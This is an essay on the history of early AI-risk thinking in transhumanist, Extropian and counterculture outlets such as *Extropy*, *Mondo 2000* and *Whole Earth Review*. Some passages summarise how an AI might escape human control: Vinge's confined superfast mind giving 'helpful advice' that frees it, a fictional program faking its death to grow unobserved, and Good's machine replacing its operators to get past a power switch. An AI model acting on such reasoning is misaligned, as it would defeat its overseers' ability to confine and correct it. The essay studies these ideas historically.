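# Countercultural, transhumanist and fringe media in the early history of AI risk

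## Who were the Extropians, and what was said about machine minds before them?

The Extropians were a small movement, centred in California in the late 1980s and 1990s, whose members wanted to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. They published a magazine, *Extropy*, and ran an email discussion list. Several people who later shaped research on the dangers of AI posted on the list, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Universities and AI companies now employ researchers to study those dangers, but between the 1970s and the 2000s much of the discussion took place in psychedelic and computer-culture magazines, home-made periodicals, mailing lists and small-press publications.

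Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and low intelligence. Max More and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom W. Bell) began Extropianism, an optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism, in 1988. More had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of the Extropians, wrote a sympathetic but critical portrait of the group, *The Extropian Creed* (2000). According to Goertzel, More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Goertzel thought "libertarian transhumanism" was a fair short name for Extropianism.

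The movement's written creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), listed five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, by which More meant markets and voluntary cooperation rather than state direction. Artificial intelligence appears as one item in a list of more than a dozen technologies that would speed things up. More favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also mocks environmentalists for their doomsday predictions and writes that innovation "excites rather than frightens us". Little in the document suggests that the Extropians' mailing list would become a home for warnings about machines.

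More's reading list puts Ayn Rand and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler alongside Timothy Leary and Robert Anton Wilson, two heroes of the psychedelic counterculture. That mixture was typical of cyberculture, the scene that grew up around personal computers, the early internet, virtual reality and cyberpunk fiction. Its best-known magazine was *Mondo 2000*. In its 1997 publicity, the Extropy Institute, the movement's organisation, quoted a reviewer who called *Extropy* "the zine of the ultimate reality hackers" and thought it far better than *Mondo 2000*. The mainstream press was less sure what to make of the movement. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, appeared under a line about "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

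### Six terms

A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, including areas as different as biology research and diplomacy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvements. A program might rewrite its own code, for example, and the new version might then find improvements that the old one missed, and so on.

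In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence ends our ability to predict events. A novelist in 1900 trying to predict 1950 was still making guesses about people, but after the singularity the main actors would not be people. Extropians used the word more loosely. In More's creed, it means a time when everything changes too fast to foresee, with no mention of superhuman minds.

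Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, for example by scanning a preserved brain in fine detail and running the scan as software. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. If engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, the robot may learn to cover the camera instead of cleaning. "Existential risk" and "alignment" are mostly later terms, so searching 1990s posts for them will miss discussions of the same ideas.

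### Who could write, who checked, what was kept

*Extropy* began as a zine, a periodical that amateurs make and distribute themselves, with a first run of 50 copies in the late summer of 1988. Zine editors print what they like, without the review by outside specialists that academic journals use to choose papers. Libraries keep journals, but copies of a zine survive if readers happen to keep them. By Goertzel's account, *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

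An unmoderated mailing list has no editor. Any subscriber can send a message to all the others within minutes, and any checking happens afterwards, in the replies. A bad argument may be refuted the same afternoon or never answered. Later readers can see the exchange only if someone saved it and has permission to show it. An unmoderated list could still restrict who joined. The early Extropians list was for paying members, and in late 1997 the Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* still listed a subscription to it among the benefits of membership, which cost $30 a year for students and $95 for ordinary members.

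### The worry before the Extropians

The fear of machine takeover is much older than these outlets and first appeared in more respectable ones. In June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, arguing that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Since people keep making machines more powerful and more self-regulating, he wrote, they are "creating our own successors". He expected the machines to treat us kindly, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to build and repair them. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The letter is satire, but its argument about dependence is a real one.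 The need Butler identified would protect people only until machines could reproduce without them.

Alan Turing (1951) returned to Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that if machines could learn to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, but did not discuss what they would want.

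Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the modern problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, starts from a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Such machines act faster than people can follow, so the harm may be done by the time an operator understands what is going wrong. They also follow instructions literally, like the genies in folk tales. Wiener's examples were a bottle factory that maximises output until unsold bottles bankrupt its owner, and a war machine, trained on a war game with badly chosen rules, that wins on points while the nation perishes. He warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which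 we really desire". Much later work on alignment starts from the same difficulty, which Wiener showed could arise in any fast machine with the wrong goal, even one that was not superintelligent.

The argument that the Extropians inherited most directly came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a chapter in the series *Advances in Computers*, put it in a few sentences, which Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, later quoted at length. In steps it runs:

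1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
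5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 assumes that each gain in ability leads to another gain of useful size, and it might not. If a machine ten per cent better than its makers can improve on itself by only five per cent, its successor by two and a half, and so on, halving each time, the chain never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Good did not show that the gains would stay large enough, and people still argue about whether they would. Safety depends entirely on the condition in step 5, which Good stated but did not resolve.

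Good held that the "survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk notes in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas by a researcher who led Yudkowsky's institute at the time, lists many more examples. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained that a power switch might not help, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. Novelists also wrote about such dangers. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a self-improving program fakes its own death so it can gather strength unobserved.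 Most of the basic fears were in print well before *Extropy* existed, but the scientists had not formed a settled group that kept arguing about them. Good asked in 1970 for an association to consider the matter, and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980. The closest thing to a standing discussion in Muehlhauser's account is the Extropians list, which opened in 1991.

### From Good's chapter to Bostrom's book

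| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | *Advances in Computers* prints Good's argument |
| 1970s | Timothy Leary, in prison, writes up a programme of space migration, intelligence increase and life extension |
| 1988 | More and Morrow bring out the first *Extropy* |
| 1989 | *Mondo 2000* begins publication in Berkeley |
| 1990 | More and Bell found the Extropy Institute |
| 1991 | The Extropians list opens |
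| 1993 | Vinge presents the singularity essay at a NASA symposium; *Whole Earth Review*, a counterculture magazine, prints a version |
| 1995 | The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, later a source of accelerationist writing, forms at the University of Warwick |
| 1996 | The list's public archive begins in July; the last printed *Extropy*, number 17, follows by September |
| 1998 | The World Transhumanist Association starts |
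| 2000 | Yudkowsky starts SL4, a mailing list on the singularity and Friendly AI (AI designed to be reliably benevolent) |
| 2002 | The Extropy Institute relaunches *Extropy* on its website |
| 2008 | The World Transhumanist Association becomes Humanity+; *H+* magazine appears, with R. U. Sirius of *Mondo 2000* as editor |
| 2009 | LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, opens |
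| 2011 | The small press Urbanomic co-publishes *Fanged Noumena*, the collected writings of the philosopher Nick Land |
| 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

The same people often moved from one outlet to the next. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that Dai, a computer engineer, posted to the Cypherpunks list (on cryptography and privacy) from 1994 to 1996, to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and has written on LessWrong since 2009. Sources disagree on some dates. Goertzel dates the first Extropian conference to 1994, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, a retrospective from inside the movement, says the institute produced conferences from 1992.

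### What survives

The public record of the Extropians list starts on 25 July 1996, five years after the list began. When a subscriber asked about older messages that summer, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, answered that there was no archive for the first five years. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the old list was private and that forwarding a message required its author's consent, so anyone publishing all the messages would need permission from "a ton of people". Freeman therefore considered anything of value on the old list "essentially lost".

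Three years later, Yudkowsky heard this from another member and, in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), compared it in capital letters to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In reply, More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically all of it and believed at least a couple of others did too. The two statements are consistent if "no archive" in 1996 meant no public archive. Private copies of the early years may well exist, but historians cannot check them. A few fragments became public by accident. Wilson (1994) forwarded a page of the list's statistics to the Cypherpunks, which shows that members posted 24 messages from 23 May to 3 June 1994, rather few for a list remembered as very busy.

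Plenty of material survives from mid-1996 onward. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* made about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors searchable in 2026, then added the successor list, for a total of about 256,000 messages over 20 years. A commenter who was on both lists says there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. The older archive's index, *Extropians*, also lists a folder of 1,633 messages as running to February 2036, presumably because somebody's computer clock was wrong.

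The magazine is better preserved. Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, assembled most of the early issues, and a reader then reported scanning seven more, which left only number 2 missing. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki index of all 17 issues, now lists the contents of number 2. The magazine is the main contemporary source for 1991 to mid-1996, and a claim that an idea "first appeared" on the list in those years usually relies on someone's memory.

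Those memories mostly come from people with a stake in the story. More and Natasha Vita-More, another leading Extropian, edited the movement's standard anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). The notes to *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), by a former administrator of the list, describe the piece as both history and self-positioning. The lists of famous members deserve some suspicion too. They usually name about ten of the roughly 2,000 people who posted, including Julian Assange and Marvin Minsky, and seldom record how much each one wrote or whether it concerned AI. *A double feature on the Extropians*, by a later admirer, even counts all three likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin among the members.

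Critics also generalise from small samples. Goertzel knew only one Extropian closely, and warned readers not to infer a psychology of the movement from that one case. Academic historians have less at stake. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, a study of mainly American sources from the 1960s onward, finds three partly conflicting pictures of the posthuman future. One rests on the unlimited freedom of the individual, another on the market's power to organise knowledge, and a third on rationally adding up interests over the long term. More's creed includes much about the individual and the market, but very little of the long-term adding up of interests on which later arguments about existential risk depend.

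## What did counterculture and cyberculture magazines say about thinking machines?

Timothy Leary, the psychologist who became famous for promoting LSD, spent part of the 1970s in prison, where he wrote *Neuropolitics* (1977). The book proposed a programme for the whole human species: space migration, intelligence increase and life extension, or SMI²LE. According to Eloff, in *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL*, Leary more or less predicted that by 2000 we would all be immortal, travelling through space and making ourselves cleverer with computers and "smart drugs", which people take in the hope of thinking or remembering better. Leary wanted to increase human intelligence, and he saw computers as aids to doing so, much like the drugs.

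John Lilly, a physician who studied dolphins and invented the isolation tank, had a much darker idea of computers. In his autobiography, *The Scientist* (1978), he describes a "solid state intelligence", a network of machines that people build and that slowly becomes independent of them. Electronics last best in cold, dry, airless conditions, while people need warmth, water and air, so once the machines can maintain themselves, they have good reason to change the planet to suit themselves.

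Lilly got this idea from visions he had on the anaesthetic ketamine, so it isn't evidence about computers, but it does contain an argument. His machines no longer need us for repairs, so Samuel Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat us kindly no longer applies. The machines and humans also want the planet in different states, which is enough for a conflict even if the machines feel no hatred. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a network of computers would want to survive at all.

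### From *High Frontiers* to *Mondo 2000*

The magazines that grew out of the psychedelic scene mostly followed Leary. *High Frontiers* started in 1984 under Ken Goffman, who called himself R. U. Sirius. Stevenson (2013), in *The web as exception*, gives its initial print run as 1,500 and describes the contents as largely unedited interviews with LSD veterans, with jokes in the margins. Terence McKenna, who did much to popularize psychedelic mushrooms, paid for part of the first issue, according to Chess in *Mondo 2000*. Sirius wrote in a memoir on the Mondo 2000 website that sales eventually reached 18,000.

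In 1988 the editors, who had been spending time with computer hackers, renamed the magazine *Reality Hackers*. That title lasted two issues. Chess reports that few people knew what a hacker was, and that shops kept shelving the magazine with true crime. In 1989 Sirius and his publisher Alison Kennedy, alias Queen Mu, relaunched it as *Mondo 2000*, and the new name worked. The Los Angeles Times (1992) put sales at 50,000 after five issues, mostly to people in their late twenties with jobs in communications and information. Stevenson gives a peak of 100,000 in 1993, compared with several thousand for *Extropy*.

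*Mondo* also began to decline that year. Time ran a cover story on cyberpunk and gave *Mondo* much of the credit for it, but Sirius left, and *Wired*, a better-funded technology magazine, launched and matched *Mondo*'s circulation by December. *Mondo*'s seventeenth and last issue is dated 1997, although some histories date its end to 1998. Chess is writing a book about the magazine with Sirius and has done dozens of interviews for it, but she calls the interviewees "deeply unreliable narrators", so the issues themselves are a safer source than people's memories of them.

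### What they printed about AI

The first *Mondo* editorial promised "Radical assaults on the limits of biology, gravity and time", which restates Leary's programme. It also included the phrase "Artificial awareness modules", which sounds like AI. In 2017 Sirius annotated the editorial for the magazine's website. Next to that phrase, he wrote that the great thing about 1989 was that you could just say things that sounded cool, because nobody knew anything about any of it.

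The contents lists of three later issues give a better idea of the proportions. Two are in Neural Archive's *Mondo 2000 n. 5* and *Mondo 2000 n.15*, and the third is from the final issue, Mondo 2000 (1997). The table counts the titles that name each subject. It also includes the topics Stevenson lists for *A User's Guide to the New Edge* (1992), the editors' best-selling anthology.

| | AI | Robots or artificial life | Virtual reality | Drugs |
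|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 5 (1992) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *User's Guide* (1992), 51 topics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No. 15 (1996) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No. 17 (1997) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only title about AI, "Artificial intelligence and sincere stupidity", is in the software reviews. No title mentions superintelligence or the obvious interviewee, Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who argued that robots would take over from humanity. Articles can discuss subjects that their titles don't mention, and three issues out of 17 is a small sample.

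The lack of an entry on artificial intelligence in the *User's Guide* is harder to explain away. Sirius said that the editors listed the themes in the back issues from A to Z, then asked themselves whether they had covered everything that obsessed their friends and wrote new entries where they found a gap. Neither step produced an entry on artificial intelligence, though aphrodisiacs, fashion and media pranks all got one.

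Other evidence supports this. In *Mondo 2000 #2 Summer 1990*, a review for a Dutch magazine, Nio (1991) was struck first by the advertisements for mind-expanding products, including a "psycho-active Brainstorm Kit", and then by the coverage of virtual reality. Nio's high point was an interview with Jaron Lanier, whose company was building a suit that would let the whole body enter a simulated world. In May 1991 somebody asked in *Mondo*'s online forum for experiences with smart drugs, and the page shown in Sirius's *Smart Drugs & Nutrients in 1991* has a thread of 633 replies. The longest piece in issue 5 on the future of the species is probably "Say goodbye to 'human'", a conversation with the transhumanist FM-2030. Its title suggests it is about people becoming something else, rather than being replaced by machines.

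In *High Tech High Life* (Gibson and Leary, 1989), published in the first issue of *Mondo*, Leary talked to William Gibson about *Neuromancer*, a novel whose plot centers on an AI that schemes to escape the legal limits on its intelligence. When Leary asked him to sum up the book in one sentence, Gibson said that it was not really about an imagined future, and that he had written it to come to terms with the awe and terror he felt at the present.

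### Is there a direct line from *Mondo* to the present?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they treat as one bundle. Eloff writes that you can trace "a pretty direct line back" from TESCREAL thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to *Wired* and the Extropians list, from there to *Mondo 2000*, and ultimately to Leary in his cell. The essay shows strong similarities between them but does not identify a writer or text that connects Leary to the TESCREAL thinkers through all of these stages.

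*Mondo* is firmly linked to *Wired* through its contributors. In Boing Boing's *First issue of Mondo 2000* (2016), Mark Frauenfelder, who wrote for *Mondo* and started his own zine under its influence, recalls that many contributors went on to *Wired*, which paid them and came out on schedule. *Wired* then covered the prospect of robots displacing us as the dominant form of life, which *Mondo* apparently had not. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed Moravec about it there in 1995. Moravec was not worried, because he expected the robots to love us. In a passage from the interview in Elon University's collection of old predictions about technology, he calls them "robot children", better suited than we are to the conditions we have made. *Wired* also interviewed Vernor Vinge about the singularity in 1995 and had profiled the Extropians in 1994.

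The link to the Extropians list is much weaker. Charles Ostman, *Mondo*'s science editor, posted to the list in October 1996. Later that month, a list member wrote that he had heard "SO MUCH" about *Mondo* but had never read it, and asked where he could get a copy. One member's reading habits prove little, but he was writing seven years after the magazine's launch, on the list that is supposed to descend from it. Sirius later edited the transhumanist magazine *H+*, which is a personal connection, but it came too late to explain where the Extropians got their ideas.

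The dates also fit poorly with Eloff's account, since *Extropy* began in 1988, when Sirius was still publishing *Reality Hackers*. The two magazines shared older influences. *Mondo* featured Leary and Robert Anton Wilson, who were also on Max More's reading list. The magazines were similar in outlook too. Stevenson reports that the film scholar Vivian Sobchack complained in the early 1990s that *Mondo* stood for a libertarianism that was "neither progressive nor democratic", and people later made much the same complaint about the Extropians. The magazines therefore seem to have had common sources, rather than one having grown out of the other.

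The connection Eloff draws is real for life extension, enhancement and a do-it-yourself attitude, but it included very little about the danger of superintelligent machines. In 1996, Max More placed an interview with Moravec in a magazine called *Rage*. More (1996), in *Moravec interview in Rage*, warned the list that they would find it on the rack with the "fleshmags". Even that interview, going by More's summary, was about selves, simulated worlds and how you would know if you were living in one.

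### How Vinge's singularity got into print

Vinge warned several kinds of audience. He told an interviewer in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a piece of about 900 words on it for *Omni*, a glossy magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

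*Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes the main passage. Vinge writes that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The passage describes the problem this poses for novelists and mentions no harm from the intelligences themselves. Anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead will need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

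Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, whose subtitle made the danger explicit, on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the hippie communes of the 1960s, was then guest-editing an issue of its successor, *Whole Earth Review*. He had been haunted by one of Vinge's novels since 1986, and asked Vinge for an article. Vinge replied that he had just given the symposium paper, and sent a revised version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In his introduction to it, Brand wrote that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction, and added, "as well it should".

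Within a year, NASA and the best-known magazine of the counterculture had both published the essay, so it is hard to call it fringe. The word "singularity" spread faster than the essay's argument. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, it already meant only a time when technology changes too fast for us to keep up, and did not require superhuman minds. By spring 1994, a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was describing enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness.

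### What Vinge argued

Vinge gives four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than humans. Large networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the brain itself. *Mondo*'s readers would have recognised most of this, because networks, brain implants and smarter people were their favourite subjects. Vinge was telling them that these, like AI, could lead to superhuman intelligence.

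Three of the four routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the previous decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge acknowledged how much his estimate depended on the power of the brain, which nobody knew. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, almost exactly Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the gap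 might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap would take about 15 years and the larger about 50. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, hardware progress might stall before closing the gap, and the singularity might never come. He also conceded that writing the software would involve "lots of false starts", so even a correct hardware forecast would give only the earliest date.

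Vinge took the idea of a runaway in machine intelligence from I. J. Good and added a reason to expect it to be fast. Natural selection tests each change by whether animals live or die. People can run tests in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such tests much faster still should pull ahead of us as we pulled ahead of the animals. Good had hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge wrote that it would not be our tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

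Vinge thought no one could stop the development of thinking machines, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first. This argument is strong as long as each step benefits whoever takes it and rivals can't check on one another. Vinge did not consider a treaty with inspections, or the possibility that people might refuse to take a step that was obviously dangerous to them.

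Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replies in the essay that if you were confined to your house, with only a narrow data link to the outside and masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of theirs. Over some years of your own time, he says, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

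The masters keep the machine because they want its "advice", so they can't simply cut the link, and they may not see where that advice leads until they have acted on it. In the *Whole Earth* version, Vinge shortened this to finding "a way to escape" and left out the role of advice.

Speed also has a disadvantage for the prisoner. If a guard takes ten minutes to read a message and reply, the prisoner experiences a 19-year wait. It would get few chances to learn from its mistakes, and the guards could take as long as they liked to test every piece of advice. That would require guards who were in no hurry, however, and Vinge's point about competition is that they would be in a hurry.

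Vinge called this kind of mind, a human one sped up, "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in quality. A dog that thought at high speed for a thousand years would not gain a single human insight, and we may compare to a strongly superhuman mind as a dog compares to us. Vinge complained that most speculation was about the weak kind. His own argument about the house is also about the weak kind, but if confinement fails against a fast human, it will hardly work against a better mind.

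The other way to keep control was to build rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. He offered no evidence for this, and engineers would have to find out case by case how much a given safeguard reduces a machine's ability.

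Vinge considers human extinction a possibility, but perhaps not the scariest one. He asks readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. A world of greater minds might still use minds of roughly human level as components. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital in our own time.

Vinge thought that if the singularity was coming anyway, people might at least choose how it came about. He wanted more attention paid to what he called intelligence amplification, or improving people with computers instead of building minds from scratch. He thought this would be much easier because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he argued, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams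 of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge's proposals for amplifying human intelligence are Leary's intelligence increase with a research plan, and a reader of *Whole Earth Review* might have expected them to lead to a happy ending. Vinge writes that he too had hoped the discussion would produce some clearly safer approaches, but that he could be sure only that these proposals might give us more options. He warns that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He adds that millions of years of evolution have made us treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from nothing might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".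 This challenges the usual assumption, which the Extropians shared, that a future is safe if its superhumans were once human.

The economist Robin Hanson later found that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to a more focused exchange, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

### Joy's case for giving technologies up

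The warning that reached the widest public came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which *Wired* published that April, dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle about whether people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of this as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines they could no longer switch off, which he then learned was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

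Joy found support for it in Moravec, who wrote that when North and South America joined, placental mammals from the north, with only slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec argued, robots would do the same to us. Their industries would compete for matter, energy and space until ordinary people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". Moravec described this future quite cheerfully, but Joy called it a textbook dystopia.

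Joy's own argument was that a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might make more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or one disturbed person could do enormous damage. Joy expected machines to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, or twenty doublings at one every eighteen months. He thought that would be enough to achieve what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

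Inspectors can guard uranium, but if a dangerous technology requires only knowledge, then that knowledge has to be restricted. Joy therefore called for "relinquishment", in which everyone would agree to hold back from the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion, or even on very clever machines. That makes his case easier to accept than Vinge's, but it also means that superintelligence is only one of several dangers he describes, and not the one he explains most carefully.

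The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Joy consulted over dinner before writing his essay, thought the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Kurzweil responded to the essay by proposing "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs but keeping the field as a whole. Drexler, for example, had long recommended building tiny machines that stop working without some ingredient rare in nature.

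Max More's reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published by the Extropy Institute on 7 May 2000, is less polite and accuses Joy of not having done his reading. More mistakenly writes that Joy overheard Kurzweil and Moravec in the bar; the other man was Searle. His first, practical objection is that six billion people will not agree to give up technologies that offer them wealth, medicine and weapons. He notes that the world has failed to stop the spread of nuclear arms, which are comparatively easy to detect. He argues that if only the responsible countries hold back, only the irresponsible ones will develop the technologies, so open societies should speed up and develop defences.

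More's second objection is moral. He says Joy reasons like Pascal, treating the possible loss as so great that almost any sacrifice seems worth it. More argues that this sacrifice would be large, because sick people would go without cures that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could have given them, and people would go on dying of old age, which he calls a "serial extinction". He adds that he wants more than mere survival, and that he would not give up the free search for knowledge even if doing so improved our odds.

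More's practical case is persuasive for germs, where the country with the best laboratories can also make the best vaccines. It is much weaker for AI, because a machine that its makers can't control endangers them first, and building it sooner doesn't protect them. More answers that we should absorb the machines as they improve, through implants and through the economy, so that there is never an "us-versus-them": "They become part of us." Vinge had considered that route seven years earlier and could not say it was safer.

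More conceded that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to move further away with every step towards it, and that people needed to put more thought into limiting it. But he insisted that a little research would have shown Joy that Extropians and other transhumanists, none of whom he named, had already addressed "the danger of explosively evolving, unfriendly AI".

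## What did Extropy magazine and the Extropians list expect from machine minds?

Anyone can check More's claim against the surviving issues of *Extropy* and the list's archive. Judging by the contents in Reboil's index, the magazine covered machine minds regularly almost from the start. In issue 2, More, who still signed himself Max T. O'Connor, reviewed Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Between issues 4 and 13, Simon D. Levy wrote a seven-part course on neural networks and related methods, the ancestors of most AI today. At least four articles dealt with uploading.

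No title refers to a danger from AI. The closest is a forum in issue 12 on "nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence systems. In issue 11, the economist Julian Simon wrote about the abstractions that lead to "scares" over population and resources. J. Storrs Hall, the most frequent outside contributor, wrote mainly about nanotechnology. Nick Szabo, the second most frequent, wrote about space settlement and smart contracts. Neural's *Extropy n.2* (1993) lists a page of T-shirts and tapes at the end of issue 10.

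By July 1996 the list had moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean. More took the opportunity to post his principles, which he said explained the attitudes that members had in common. The next morning the economist Robin Hanson, in a reply to More (1996), wondered how far they did. Hanson had surveyed members on their personality types and birth order, and guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. More wanted to broaden the appeal of the ideas. Hanson said in a second reply that he had no interest in spreading an idea that most members weren't attracted to.

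The two most relevant principles are dynamic optimism and spontaneous order. Dynamic optimism meant expecting a good future and working for it, unlike faith, which More thought makes people passive by promising "progress as a gift bestowed on us by superior forces". His case for spontaneous order was that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, while market prices carry more information than any one person could gather. Someone who thinks this way will want to know what a machine mind would earn and what it would cost to run, and the magazine's two most detailed articles on machine minds address those questions.

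### Hanson's contract lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the guess that people will copy human brains into computers before they learn to program human-level intelligence. Hanson thought computers might match the brain's raw power long before then, which could make copying a brain easier than designing one. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding the software, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers might model each small unit of a brain and the connections between them, and the model would act like the original person even if no one knew how the whole brain thinks.

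His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from somebody to pay for a second copy of her. She doesn't mind whether she has a twin, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. If its wage will cover its upkeep and some minimum standard of living, she agrees. If the wage is higher, the copy can borrow the price of its brain and body and repay it out of earnings.

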